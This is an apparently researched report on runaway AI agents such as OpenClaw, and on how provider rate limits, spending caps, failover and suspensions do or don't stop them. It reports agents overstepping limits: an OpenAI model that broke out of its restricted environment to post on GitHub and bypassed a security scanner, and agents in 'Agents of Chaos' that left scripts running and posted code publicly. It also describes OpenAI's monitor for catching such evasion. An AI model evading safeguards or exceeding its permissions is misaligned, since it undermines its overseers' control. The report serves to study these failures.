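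*From 429s to Guardrails* (Maeve, 2026) describes a case at Ncubelabs, a company that builds agent systems. It had turned on heartbeats for about two dozen OpenClaw agents, many of which shared one Anthropic key, and together they exceeded the rate limit. Anthropic applied the limit to the whole account, so low-value heartbeats could crowd out more important requests. The agents then retried without coordinating, which added to the load and left less capacity for interactive work. The company restored service by turning off most of the heartbeats and sending the rest to another model or provider. Ncubelabs sells help with this kind of problem, but it was describing its own mistakes and had little reason to exaggerate them.

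### The health check that made 300 calls a day

Refused requests can alert an agent's owner even when they don't stop the agent. In *The Autonomous Agent Trap*, Shifu describes an OpenClaw assistant that ran on Google's Gemini models and began to return 429 errors. The errors only annoyed Shifu at first, but the dashboard suggested that the agent had used up a daily quota of 1,500 requests on a day when Shifu had not spoken to it.

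Shifu downloaded the logs and wrote two scripts to reconstruct the agent's activity. The only scheduled task was a health check every 55 minutes, or about 26 a day, in which the agent was supposed to look for stalled processes, kill them, and check the memory. In the check Shifu examined most closely, the agent made 12 tool calls over 6.2 minutes, including a web search. Each tool call also meant a model call, so 26 checks a day at that rate would come to more than 300 model calls.

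Google was refusing requests under a limit of about 15 a minute, not under the daily quota. OpenClaw kept retrying them while further checks queued up, and at one point the agent sent 12 requests in 40 seconds. The health check averaged only about two calls a minute, so bursts of retries and queued work had triggered the limit, rather than the wasteful checks themselves. Shifu fixed the problem by emptying the agent's instructions and giving the job to a short script that doesn't use a model.

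Google's limit was useful here because it was low. Twelve requests in a minute would be 0.3 percent of what Anthropic allows on its Start tier for Opus 5.5, so a customer there would have received no error and might not have looked at the logs for weeks. Even a daily quota of 1,500 requests would not stop the example loop, which makes 1,440 calls a day.

### Subscription windows

People who pay a flat monthly fee face limits over much longer periods. On 28 July 2025, Anthropic announced weekly limits for subscribers (quoted in Willison, 2025). Some users had been running Claude Code around the clock, and one had consumed "tens of thousands in model usage on a $200 plan." Anthropic expected the limits to affect fewer than 5 percent of subscribers. They took effect on 28 August, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic is putting a limit on a Claude AI feature* (2025). Anthropic called these uses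 remarkable and said it wanted to enable them, so it evidently had enthusiasts in mind rather than runaway agents. But a forgotten agent that runs all night uses up the allowance in the same way.

Most paid plans now have a five-hour limit and a weekly limit. Anthropic says the five-hour period begins with the user's first message, and the full allowance returns when it ends. The weekly allowance returns at a fixed time assigned to the account. Anthropic's *What is the Max plan?* lists both limits for the $100-a-month Max plan, plus a separate weekly one for Fable models. Verified accounts on Ultra, a higher plan, have only weekly limits. Anthropic gives the Max allowance as five times that of the cheaper Pro plan, not in tokens, so a subscriber can't calculate in advance how long the example loop would run.

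Five-hour and weekly limits stop an agent more effectively than per-minute limits because a refusal can last for hours or days. Ten retries with backoff will run out well before a window with three hours left resets. If a looping agent used up its five-hour allowance in two hours, it would be unable to continue for the next three. If something restarted it after each reset, it would repeat this pattern until it had used the weekly allowance, then do nothing until the weekly reset. The wait also gives the user several hours to see the message that the account has reached its limit.

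However, an always-on assistant can restart itself when the limit's window resets, much as a retrying agent does when a monthly cap resets. Its next heartbeat succeeds, so the limit reduces the damage per week but doesn't end it.

Subscribers can also pay to continue past a usage limit. Anthropic's *Manage usage credits for paid Claude plans* describes an opt-in setting that bills requests beyond the five-hour or weekly limit at the ordinary API price, until the user reaches a monthly spending limit or runs out of prepaid credit. Users can set the monthly limit to unlimited and have Anthropic refill the credit automatically, in which case neither the usage limits nor the prepaid balance stops the agent while payments succeed. Anthropic offers a similar option for business plans that charge per seat. Its usage-based Enterprise plans have no included allowance and charge for every token.

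Agents built on other companies' software can also fall under the subscription windows. Anthropic planned to meter them separately but paused the plan on 15 June 2026, before it took effect, according to its *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan*. An OpenClaw agent that uses a subscriber's login therefore still draws on the same five-hour and weekly allowances as the subscriber's own conversations.

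Anthropic can change the allowances at its discretion. In May 2026, after a deal with SpaceX for more computing power, it doubled Claude Code's five-hour limits on most paid plans and raised the per-minute limits for customers who pay by the token. 9to5Google's *Claude Code is getting higher usage limits, doubled for most users* reports a 1,500 percent increase in the lowest tier's input-token limit, to sixteen times the old one. Agents that had filled the old allowance would have used about 6 percent of the new one. Customers had asked for higher limits, but the change also made a rate limit less likely to interrupt or reveal a runaway agent.

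### Switching to another account or model

Some harnesses respond to a long refusal by switching to another account or model. According to OpenClaw's *Model failover*, when a provider refuses its requests, the program makes up to ten attempts with the same model, then tries another account with the same provider if the owner has set one up, and then moves to the next model on a list of fallbacks. It switches on "weekly limit reached" just as it does on an ordinary 429, and also when an account has run out of credit. OpenClaw's *Retry policy* explains that, by default, the program doesn't let the provider's client library wait more than 60 seconds before retrying, so that it can switch sooner.

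For instance, an owner can list an OpenAI subscription first and a key billed by the token second. When the subscription reaches its limit, OpenClaw records when the allowance resets and switches to the key. The owner probably wanted a reliable assistant, but this setup replaces a fixed weekly allowance with a bill that grows until a spending limit stops it.

The owner has to configure these alternatives, and OpenClaw doesn't always use the fallback models. If the user picked a specific model for a session, the program reports the failure and stops. Scheduled jobs use the fallback list unless the owner turns it off, so runs that nobody is watching are among those most likely to continue. If one of the fallback models runs on the owner's machine, the agent can continue there after every provider has refused it.

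## When is a well-meaning user's agent stopped by abuse detection or account suspension?

Spending and rate limits depend only on how much a customer uses a model. Providers also have rules about what customers may do with their models and which software they may use to reach them, and can suspend a customer who breaks them. A suspension can stop a runaway agent before it has spent much. But most useless loops break no rule, so a provider that looks only for violations wouldn't stop them.

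### What Anthropic enforces

Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists three grounds for banning an account: opening it from an unsupported location, violating the terms of service, and repeatedly violating the Usage Policy, which sets out prohibited uses.

The terms relevant to agents are mostly about credentials. When a subscriber signs in, they receive an OAuth token that lets software send requests under their subscription. Developers can instead use an API key, with usage billed by the amount of text processed. Anthropic's *Legal and compliance* forbids other companies from offering the Claude login in their applications, sending their users' requests through subscription credentials, or collecting those credentials. Companies that install Claude Code in their products may not resell Claude usage. The advertised allowances are also based on "ordinary, individual usage," which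 presumably excludes a login shared by a team. Anthropic says it may enforce the credential rules without prior notice.

The mildest measure is a warning, which, like a spend alert, goes to a person while the agent continues. Anthropic warns API customers when violations across the whole account reach certain thresholds, so one faulty agent can get a company a warning even if its other agents behave well. Anthropic can also put an organization on hold for "unusual activity," or suspend or terminate an account. Suspension stops every agent on the account, along with the owner's own conversations.

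A suspension doesn't end when a per-minute rate limit or monthly spending limit resets, and the owner usually has to appeal. It can therefore stop an always-on assistant that would otherwise resume after each reset. A mistaken suspension is also much worse for the customer than a mistaken rate-limit error (HTTP 429).

### Bans and appeals

A banned user appeals by logging in with the banned account and filling out a form. Members of an organization on hold can click a button to request a review. Anthropic warns that replies are taking longer than normal. It publishes the number of bans and appeals every six months:

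| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Successful appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

The 2024 figures come from Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025), and the latest come from its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). For late 2025, the ban count comes from an earlier edition of *System Trust and Reporting*, and the appeal figures are Anthropic's, as quoted by the campaign site No AI Lockout. Anthropic banned 690,000 accounts and received 35,000 appeals in the first half of 2025, according to *System Trust and Reporting* (2025).

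In early 2026 Anthropic banned about 63,000 accounts a day, so software must have made most of the decisions. The 42,000 overturned bans are 0.4 percent of the total. The share of mistaken bans is probably higher than that, because some people with a good case never appeal. It is probably lower than the 10.6 percent of appeals that succeeded, because people who believe they did nothing wrong are more likely to appeal. The success rate tripled from one half-year to the next, but the totals don't show whether Anthropic made more mistakes or became more willing to correct them.

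Anthropic doesn't break these figures down by reason for the ban. Many of the accounts may have belonged to fraudsters who open them in bulk, and there is no way to tell how many belonged to people running agents, let alone runaway ones.

### Traffic that resembles resale or fraud

An always-on assistant with several sub-agents can produce traffic similar to that of a resold subscription, where many people's requests go through one login. Both can send heavy traffic that continues through the night and jumps between unrelated subjects. The example loop alone sends a request every minute of the day, which is normal for an API key but odd for a consumer subscription. Anthropic doesn't specify what counts as "unusual activity," so an owner can't know in advance whether an agent will trigger a review.

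A provider can also restrict accounts it doesn't yet trust. When Anthropic removed the five-hour limit for verified Ultra subscribers in October 2026, it kept the limit for newer accounts until they complete verification. It said this was to prevent fraud and abuse, according to Infobae's *Anthropic cambia el nombre de sus planes Claude Max 5x y 20x* (2026). A runaway agent would therefore usually stop sooner on a new account than on a verified one.

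Automated checks can also react to unusual software. In *Account Suspended for Gemini CLI / Antigravity*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a user suspected that an outdated version of Google's own program had triggered an automatic suspension by letting them log in but failing to execute commands. The user had submitted several appeals without an answer. Google's reply referred to suspensions over third-party tools and didn't confirm the user's explanation.

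### Google's suspensions of OpenClaw users

In February 2026 Google suspended many users of Antigravity, its coding application, because they had connected OpenClaw to their accounts. An OpenClaw plugin used Antigravity logins to reach Gemini models at a subsidised price. Around 12 to 14 February, subscribers began reporting HTTP 403 (permission refused) errors. According to PiunikaWeb (2026), some were paying $250 a month. They saw a notice that Google had disabled the service over a violation of its terms, but they had received no warning email or grace period and could find no obvious way to appeal.

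According to Digital Watch's *OpenClaw users face account suspensions under Google AI rules* (2026), Google said that OpenClaw users were using Antigravity's servers to power unauthorized products, and that its systems had flagged the usage as malicious. The extra traffic had also degraded the service. Google states in its FAQ, quoted by the blogger DeepakNess, that using an Antigravity login with outside software may lead to suspension or termination. It recommends an API key for people who want to use another coding agent with Gemini.

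Users described the effects in the forum thread *Account Restricted Without WARNING*. One connected OpenCode, which is also an outside coding agent, and lost access after a day. The suspension also blocked Gemini CLI, Google's own command-line agent. Another user said their only change to Antigravity was adding an extension. A third waited three weeks before Google's support staff replied that they could not restore the account.

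In *[Urgent] Mass 403 ToS Bans on Gemini API/Antigravity* (2026), a user guessed that Google's system identified the program sending the requests and blocked the account instead of applying a rate limit. The user asked for a list of permitted programs so that customers could check before connecting one.

Google then reversed the suspensions. In *Gemini Disabled on Antigravity IDE, How to Restore Access?*, a staff member announced that all accounts affected by the third-party tool rule would be unbanned automatically. One participant said they had regained access, but another reported a new suspension for using an outside tool with Gemini Code Assist, Google's programming assistant. According to a later PiunikaWeb article (2026), Google kept the rule but promised clear steps for restoring accounts in future.

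The threads don't show how many OpenClaw users Google suspended. The published reasons for the suspensions concern the login and the load on Google's servers, not what any agent was doing. An agent that usefully sorted its owner's email was as likely to lose access as one that had looped for a week. With an API key, the looping agent could have continued until it reached a spending or rate limit.

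### Anthropic's move to metered billing

Anthropic objected to the same practice but didn't announce mass suspensions. On 3 April 2026, Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, announced that from noon Pacific time the next day, subscriptions would no longer cover use through outside tools such as OpenClaw. Subscribers could still run these tools with an API key or through "extra usage," which Anthropic bills separately from the subscription. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts off third-party tools like OpenClaw for Claude subscribers* (2026) reports that each affected subscriber received a one-time credit equal to a month's fee and could ask for a full refund.

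Cherny said Anthropic had not designed its subscriptions for the way people used these tools and was prioritizing customers of its own products and its API. According to Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026), heavy users had been running such agents for a flat $20 a month. At API prices, $20 pays for about an hour and a half of the example loop.

Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw and had since joined OpenAI, suspected a commercial motive, saying that Anthropic had copied popular features into its own software before shutting out open-source tools. Cherny answered that the change was "more about engineering constraints" and said he had contributed code to make OpenClaw use the cache more efficiently, according to The Indian Express' *‘First they copy…’ OpenClaw creator hits back at Anthropic policy charging extra* (2026). Both explanations may be true, since steering agents to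 its own products would also help Anthropic manage its capacity, but neither concerns runaway agents.

The change would have stopped looping and useful agents at the same moment, unless the subscriber had turned on extra usage. In that case, both would have continued until they reached a spending limit.

It is unclear how Anthropic bills such agents now. In June, Anthropic said they still drew on subscription limits. But in July, Junaid (2026), in *[PSA] Anthropic's Method to Losing Goodwill in a Few Easy Steps*, wrote that Anthropic billed him by the token for using Pi, another outside coding agent, and that Pi warned users about this billing. Junaid's post is openly hostile to Anthropic, though he was reporting his own bill. Anthropic may treat Pi and OpenClaw differently, or one of the statements may have been out of date.

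Since October, Max subscribers have also received $100 a month in API credits, and Ultra subscribers have received $200. They can use these credits through an API key. The Max credit would pay for about eight hours of the uncached example loop on Opus 5.5.

### Hugging Face's guide to switching models

The restrictions gave some owners a reason to leave Anthropic's models. On 27 March, a week before Cherny's announcement, Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models, published *Liberate your OpenClaw* (2026), a guide for people whose agents had lost access. The guide covers using an open model through Hugging Face's own service, which passes requests to various providers, or running one on the owner's computer.

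In the hosted setup, the owner creates a Hugging Face credential, enters it in OpenClaw and chooses a model. The guide recommends GLM-5 because of its scores on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. Another company still runs the model and can refuse requests. Hugging Face has a commercial interest in this option, but it also gives full instructions for the local one.

To run the agent locally, the owner installs llama.cpp, a free program for running models on ordinary computers, and starts a server with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. According to the guide, this model works well with 32 gigabytes of memory. The owner then gives OpenClaw an address on the same machine and checks that the server responds. The guide promises "zero API costs" and freedom to experiment without rate limits. It also suggests giving the owner's usual agent the link and asking it for help, so one agent can do much of the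 work of moving others off their provider.

None of the setup steps caps the number of calls or the running time. An owner who follows the local instructions therefore loses the provider's limits and has no others unless the harness already includes some. Axios also reported that some users were considering local models to avoid usage limits altogether. Neither source gives a number for how many people switched, but a rule meant to protect one company's capacity left those who did with agents that no provider could stop.

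### Actions that resemble an attack

An agent's actions can also trigger abuse detection. An agent trying to repair a network connection may probe other machines, and one that has lost its password may search for another. Repeating a failed login a thousand times looks like password guessing. The user wants none of this, but a provider that sees the commands in the agent's requests has good reason to suspect an attack. Unlike a spending cap, this kind of check could stop an agent after a few dangerous actions, even if it has spent little.

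If an agent downloads a web page containing prohibited material, the harness may resend that page to the model with every later call as part of the agent's history. The example loop would send it 1,440 times a day. If Anthropic counts each copy separately, a single page could push the account past a warning threshold, but Anthropic doesn't explain how it counts repeated text. The warning might alert the owner to a stuck agent, though Anthropic would describe the problem as misuse.

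Most of the loops described earlier contain nothing suspicious. An agent that keeps asking for a "real output," or wakes every minute to find it has nothing to do, sends harmless text. A provider could recognize it as a runaway only by examining successive steps and judging whether they were achieving anything.

### Monitoring a whole run

OpenAI has built a system that checks a model's successive steps for unauthorized actions, but not for useless ones. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 20 July 2026) describes the company's internal use of a model trained to work for very long periods. When earlier models met an obstacle such as a restriction on network access, they usually stopped and returned to the user, but the new model often kept trying. In one test, OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat service. The model spent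 an hour finding a weakness in its restricted environment, then published the results on GitHub, as the benchmark's instructions required.

In another case, a security scanner blocked the model from using a credential, and the model bypassed the scanner. OpenAI concluded that checking one action at a time was no longer enough, because each step could look acceptable while the sequence led to something the user would not have approved.

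OpenAI paused its internal use of the model. It turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions better during long runs, and built a monitor that reviews the full sequence of actions for signs that the model is evading a restriction. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who examines what happened and decides whether to continue. This is closer to a circuit breaker's half-open state than a monthly reset is, because someone checks the agent before it resumes.

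OpenAI tested the system by replaying a small set of earlier situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. In one of the missed actions, an agent whose commands all hung tried to kill every process it had permission to kill, but the command timed out before it took effect. OpenAI restored limited access and, after several weeks, had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards. It gives no detection or false-alarm rate, but says the first version was deliberately cautious and it has been working to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

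This was OpenAI's own deployment, and the users who received the alerts were its staff. The article doesn't say that OpenAI pauses customers' agents in the same way.

Such monitoring also takes a lot of computing power. By August, OpenAI was aiming to send an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity, using about 20 percent as much computing power as the models being monitored, according to SmarterX, a company that produces a podcast on AI news. In 30 minutes the example loop makes 30 calls and spends $6.30, whereas Anthropic's $500 cap would stop it only after almost 40 hours. If monitoring raised the price in proportion to the computing power, it would add about $60 a day to the loop's $302.

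A monitor built to detect evasion might still not flag the example loop, because the loop evades nothing. Neither Anthropic's enforcement pages nor OpenAI's article describes a check for agents that only repeat themselves. Repetition alone would be a poor sign of a runaway agent, because useful agents also repeat commands, such as running tests after every change to a program.

Some customers may get less of this monitoring. Under Anthropic's Zero Data Retention option, available only to some organizations, the company doesn't keep the content of requests after answering them. Other customers reach Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud. *Legal and compliance* mentions both arrangements but doesn't say whether Anthropic monitors these customers less closely. A provider that stores nothing still receives a record of the run if the agent sends its full history with every call, at least until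 the harness shortens that history.

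## What ended the runaway runs on record, and what had they done by then?

Few accounts of runaway agents establish what ended the run. In those that do, a person or the agent itself usually ended it, and a provider's limit seldom did. People mostly write about the runs that no limit stopped in time, so this doesn't show that limits rarely work. The accounts give more detail on what the agents had done by then. Some of the damage took only a few model calls, and some of the activity would have continued without the model.

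One widely repeated story, about a loop that ran for eleven days and cost $47,000, is unverified, so it can't serve as evidence.

### The catalogue of 63 overruns

Khan built the catalogue of budget overruns from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults. Khan searched the reports of 21 agent projects for terms such as "budget," "infinite loop" and "runaway." At least 1,000 users had bookmarked each project, and each either offered a budget setting or had a report about runaway costs. Khan kept 110 entries from 2023 to April 2026. Of these, 63 are confirmed overruns, 28 are cases in which maintainers admitted that a cost control was missing or broken, 14 are requests for such a control, and 5 are borderline cases.

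A second rater, who had not seen Khan's labels, sorted 113 entries into fixed bugs, unfixed bugs, statements by maintainers and feature requests. (Three of them were duplicates left over from renumbering.) The two raters agreed on 101. Cohen's kappa corrects this for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, 0.894, and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, about 0.35 given how common each label was. Kappa is 0.837, which is high. But it doesn't validate the number 63, because Khan separately made the split into confirmed overruns, gaps, requests and borderline cases, so that number depends more on Khan's own judgment than one would think from the kappa.

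Khan also sorted all 110 entries by cause, and on this the raters agreed only moderately:

| Cause | Entries | Frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Retry loops | 27 | 12 |
| Costs that are hard to see | 22 | 9 |
| Growing prompts | 13 | 7 |
| Growing storage | 13 | 5 |
| No budget control in the framework | 12 | 6 |
| Sub-agents sharing one budget | 11 | 6 |
| Settings for the provider silently dropped | 6 | 3 |
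| Images and other media that inflate costs | 6 | 2 |

Many of the recorded cases are not runaway agents. In one project, a component that monitors the agent sent up to 2 million tokens in a single call. Such a call is expensive, but there is no loop to interrupt, and a provider that adds up the cost after each call can only refuse the next one.

Most of the reported losses are smaller than headlines about agent costs suggest. The largest, about $2,150, came from a single user and makes up much of the catalogue's total. A fault in compaction cost a Claude Code user $235 in four days. At that rate, the $500 cap on Anthropic's Start tier would have stopped the spending after eight and a half days.

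Khan doesn't count how many runs ended because of a provider limit, a person, a crash or a cap in the framework. The catalogue does record that developers fixed the Claude Code fault in two days and several others on the day someone reported them, but the date of a fix doesn't show when or how the original run stopped. Khan also found no case in which something prevented the overrun before a user had paid, though a catalogue of overruns would be unlikely to include one that was prevented.

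Khan states that reports chosen because something went wrong can't show how common overruns are. As a partial check, Khan examined 20 other projects, chosen by popularity instead of by complaints about cost, and found at least one possible case in 12 of them. One person classified all the cases, often after reading only the start of a discussion. Even an accurate count of affected projects wouldn't show what share of runs go wrong.

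The selection also hides many of the runs that limits stopped early. Suppose there are 10,000 runaway runs, and an early limit stops 9,000 of them after a few dollars. If one in 1,000 of those owners reports the problem, and one in 20 of the other 1,000 owners does, there will be 9 reports of runs stopped early and 50 of the rest. A reader of the reports would conclude that early limits stopped about 15 percent of the runs, when they actually stopped 90 percent. These numbers are invented, but the bias probably runs in this direction. Runaway agents on their owners' hardware are even harder to find through reports, because owners who receive no bill for a loop have no reason to complain about its cost.

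### Two agents told to keep talking

The conversation between two agents mentioned at the start probably lasted about an hour, not nine days. The nine-day figure comes from the February 2026 version of *Agents of Chaos*. The paper's website, which links to the logs, now gives a duration of about one hour on 8 February and no token count.

The two versions also differ on what ended the exchange. The February version mentions that the owner intervened after more than a week, but elsewhere describes the exchange as still going on. According to the website, the agents stopped the scheduled jobs that kept it going. The website's account is more credible because it gives a date and readers can check it against the logs.

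The user who kept prompting the agents to write more did so in an earlier incident, separate from the experiment. The agents' owner saw two of them replying to each other, panicked and shut one down. Even after learning of the user's part in it, the researchers were interested enough in the idea to try to produce a real loop on purpose.

The 60,000 tokens in the February version would have cost only $1.20 even at Opus 5.5's output price. The two agents, Ash and Flux, ran on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot.

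The conversation was the last of four attempts by a researcher, who didn't own the agents, to make them loop. In the first, the researcher asked Ash to keep checking its files until nothing had changed. Ash waited about three minutes, found no further changes and stopped. In the third, Flux mistook its own messages for those of a copy of itself and began posting its source code publicly to compare the two. It sorted out the confusion and ended the exchange after about six minutes. So the agents stopped without help in three of the four attempts, if the website is right about the last one. This is some evidence that models often end their own loops, though it comes from one model and only four trials.

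The second attempt produced the two endless shell scripts mentioned earlier. The researcher asked Ash to write the time of its last check into a file and to monitor the same file for changes, so that each check would create something new to check. Ash wrote one script to update the file and another to watch it, started both in the background and reported that the setup was complete, so it didn't loop itself. When the researcher asked what would happen with ten files, Ash correctly predicted wasted resources and processes that would be hard to kill, but it offered to build a larger version and left the two scripts running.

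To the provider, this was a short conversation that ended normally, leaving no further requests to refuse. The case report doesn't mention anyone stopping the scripts later.

The researchers also caused a loop by accident while setting up the agents. They told an agent to check its email and respond when appropriate, but didn't specify when a message was finished, so it repeatedly answered messages it had already answered. They ended the loop by rewriting the instruction, first asking the agent to keep track of its replies and then restricting it to unread mail. They couldn't take back the duplicate emails.

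### A network scan billed by Amazon

In May 2026 an agent tried to scan DN42, a hobbyist network whose volunteers practice running the technology behind internet backbones. The scan reportedly cost the agent's owner $6,531.30. The bill came from Amazon Web Services (AWS), where the agent had rented cloud servers, not from a model provider. Lan Tian, one of the volunteers, published an account within days, *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (2026).

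The agent first appeared on 9 May, when it asked DN42's administrators to register it so that it could index the network. According to its message, its instructions prevented it from writing code in repositories, and the AWS key its owner had given it would expire the following week. The volunteers told it to read the registration guide and ask its owner for permission. It later submitted a registration and set up its servers.

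Scans are fairly common on DN42. According to *AI agent bankrupted their operator while trying to scan DN42* (2026), a bilingual copy of the post, people planning one usually announce it on the mailing list, let others opt out and keep the request rate reasonable. This agent's plans worried some of the volunteers, who suspected it was looking for machines to attack. Others amused themselves with it. Lan Tian describes misleading the agent, wasting its outbound traffic on AWS and trying tarpits, which feed useless material to automated visitors. Other people may therefore have deliberately added to the bill, though the owner may have meant no harm.

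The task could also have been endless if the agent had taken it literally. The post includes a calculation of how long it would take to scan fd00::/8, the block of private addresses that DN42's addresses come from. The block contains 2^120 addresses, or about 1.3 × 10^36, so a complete scan at a billion addresses a second would take about 4 × 10^19 years.

The owner noticed the charges and shut the agent down after about 24 hours. *an ai agent burned 6531 on aws to scan* (2026), a blog post about the incident, quotes the owner's explanation: "the cost too high and much charges on card." The owner also promised to start a smaller agent, with a restricted AWS key and a scanning limit of 100 megabits per second.

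The exact size of the bill is less certain. On 10 May someone claiming to be the owner emailed the mailing list, said the bill was $6,531.30 and asked for donations in cryptocurrency. The volunteers refused. The published figure appears to come from this email, and its anonymous sender had a reason to exaggerate because they were asking for money. One volunteer had already suspected a scam when the agent's first message appeared.

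If the bill is real and covers those 24 hours, the servers cost about $272 an hour, or 22 times as much as the example loop. None of that spending would have counted toward a limit at the model provider. If the agent had also spent money on its model at the example loop's rate, under Anthropic's $500 cap, Anthropic would have started refusing its requests after almost 40 hours. By then the AWS bill would have been about $10,800, and the servers would have kept running at the same hourly cost.

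### An agent whose subscription lapsed

A provider cut off the agent described in *The Container That Forgot to Stop*, a blog post by the agent's operator. The agent ran in a container, an isolated software environment, on a laptop in the operator's office and used Kimi K2.5 over the network. The subscription expired around 5 March, and after that the server refused every request with HTTP 403. The agent's heartbeat kept firing every ten minutes.

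When the operator looked at the agent's records on 7 March, they showed a stagnation measure of zero and a self-assessment of "PROGRESS CONTINUOUS." The last entry was two days old, so presumably nothing had updated the file since the model became unavailable. At one heartbeat every ten minutes, the harness would have sent almost 300 failed requests in those two days.

It is debatable whether this agent was a runaway. The operator had shut down much of the project around it but shortened its heartbeat interval from thirty minutes to ten to keep it responsive on the site 4claw. The refusal stopped the model calls at no cost, but it didn't alert the operator or end the process. If the operator had renewed the subscription for another reason, the agent could have resumed at its next heartbeat.

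Limits were also involved in two cases described earlier. Google's spend cap paused a customer's account four days after a Deep Research job had apparently failed, and rate-limit errors led an OpenClaw user to discover a wasteful health check.

### Damage that costs cents

A spending limit caps the cost of the model's computation, which has little to do with how much harm an agent's commands can do. In another experiment in *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher emailed Ash a secret and then asked it to delete the message. Ash had no tool for deleting single messages. After looking for alternatives, it suggested resetting the email account, and the researcher approved this twice. Ash reset the account and lost access to its mail, but didn't properly check that the secret was gone.

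The researcher was pushing for a drastic response, so this was not a runaway, but an agent stuck on an obstacle could issue a similar command on its own. On Opus 5.5, a call the size of those in the example loop costs 21 cents, whether the command it returns lists files or deletes them. Even the smallest prepaid balance pays for several calls, and an agent can do serious damage on its first.

A lower limit still helps, because it leaves the agent fewer chances to do something destructive. Let L be the spending limit, c the cost of a call and q the chance that any one call causes irreversible damage. If the calls are independent, the chance of at least one such event before the limit stops the agent is

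1 − (1 − q)^(L/c)

If the risk of damage per call, q, is one in a thousand, a $500 limit allows about 2,380 calls on Opus 5.5, which together carry a 91 percent chance of damage. A $20 limit allows 95 calls and reduces that chance to 9 percent. On Claude Haiku 5.5, a call of this size costs about half a cent, so the same $20 pays for 3,800 calls. If the risk per call were the same, the chance of damage would be 98 percent.

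Real calls aren't independent. A stuck agent may repeat one harmless command forever, so q stays close to zero. Or it may try more drastic commands as the mild ones fail, as Ash did with its email, so the risk rises the longer it runs. An early cut-off helps much more in the second case.

Limits are better at containing harm that grows evenly with each call. An agent that sends one unwanted email per call can send about 95 before a $20 limit stops it, and the owner can calculate that number in advance. But the number of calls may still be a poor measure of the harm. In a deliberate test, one of the researchers disabled the agents' email server by sending about ten messages, each with a 10-megabyte attachment.

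### Work left half done

A provider refuses a request without checking what the agent has just changed on the user's machine. Suppose an agent is renaming a function that appears in 40 files of a program. It spends 5 steps finding the files, 40 editing them one at a time, and 5 testing the result. The program is broken from the first edit until the last. If a limit stops the agent at a random point in these 50 steps, it has a 78 percent chance of leaving the program broken.

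This may not matter much for the runaway agent, since its user no longer wants its work. But a looping agent that uses up an organization-wide limit can also stop a useful agent halfway through its edits.

Quinn, another agent in *Agents of Chaos*, also ran on Kimi K2.5. When it wrote about subjects politically sensitive in China, Moonshot's server repeatedly cut off its responses with an "unknown error." A summary of one researcher's work on censorship in language models broke off mid-sentence. When the user asked for help debugging the error, the agent started composing the same summary again, and the response failed again. The content of the text caused the cutoffs, not a spending limit, but the effect on the task was similar. The user got part of an answer, and the agent couldn't explain why the rest was missing.

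Agents that abandon a task can also waste other people's time. About two months before the scanning incident, another agent applied to join DN42. Lan Tian reports that it submitted a correct registration, but its network never appeared in DN42's routing table, so it never connected to the other participants. The reason is unknown, and a provider limit is only one possibility. Volunteers had spent time on a registration that was never used.

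### What continues after the model is refused

The cases include several things that an agent can start and that outlast its access to the model. Each requires a different action to stop it:

| What the agent or its harness started | What happens when the provider refuses requests | What stops it |
|---|---|---|
| Background scripts, as in *Agents of Chaos* | They continue unchanged | Killing the processes on the machine |
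| Rented servers, as in Lan Tian's account | They continue, and so does their bill | Shutting them down at the cloud company |
| Scheduled model calls, as in *The Container That Forgot to Stop* | They fail, then work again if access returns | Deleting the schedule or stopping the harness |

An owner can't stop any of these without knowing they exist. The agent's history may be the easiest place to find them, because it contains the commands that started them. An owner who sees a refusal in an error message and assumes the agent has stopped may not look there. In the DN42 case, each hour of not looking would have cost about $272.

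A refusal can also prevent an agent from cleaning up after itself. According to the website, Ash and Flux ended their conversation by stopping their own scheduled jobs, which required working model calls. A spending limit that cut them off half an hour earlier would have ended the conversation sooner but left those jobs in place, where they could restart it when access returned.

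## What does it cost to leave an agent running on one's own hardware?

Owners who run models locally pay for the machine, electricity and wear, even though they have what Hugging Face promises as "zero API costs". They also give up whatever other work the machine could have done. One more model call costs much less than this total because the owner has already bought the machine.

### The purchase and what comes after it

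The blog post *Still 141 tok/s Per Stream at 8-Way Concurrency* (2026) describes an always-on home server with two Nvidia RTX 5090 graphics cards, which together cost $6,000 to $8,000. The owner's agents use it to run Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters. On one day in August, the server received about 224 million input tokens and generated 2.25 million, roughly three times what the example loop would use. The post puts the electricity at $11 a month and a subscription for the same work at about $30. Saving $20 a month would recover the hardware cost in 25 to 33 years.

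According to a note at the end of the post, two language models did the research and writing, and the post's figures for reused text conflict. But its main point is easier to believe because it counts against the owner's purchase.

None of the measurements discussed here show how much a month of looping shortens a machine's life. If constant use ruined a $7,000 machine in four years, which is a harsh assumption, the wear would cost $4.80 a day. But much of a computer's loss in value happens whether or not it is busy, and some cards have recently become more expensive. According to the post, the retail price of the larger RTX PRO 6000 rose from $8,565 in March 2025 to $16,000 in August 2026.

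A looping agent also slows down the owner's other agents. *SiliconBench* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested programs that run models on desktops with unified memory, which the processor and graphics chip share. On a 64-gigabyte machine with Apple's M5 Pro chip, Qwen3.8-27B wrote a token about every 0.1 seconds when handling one request. With four requests at once, two of the programs took about 0.45 seconds to write each token of a request. In those programs, a useful agent sharing the machine with three looping ones would therefore write at less than a quarter of its normal speed. This slowdown may be the greatest harm a runaway agent does to an owner who needs the machine, but it does none overnight if nothing else is running.

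### Electricity per million tokens

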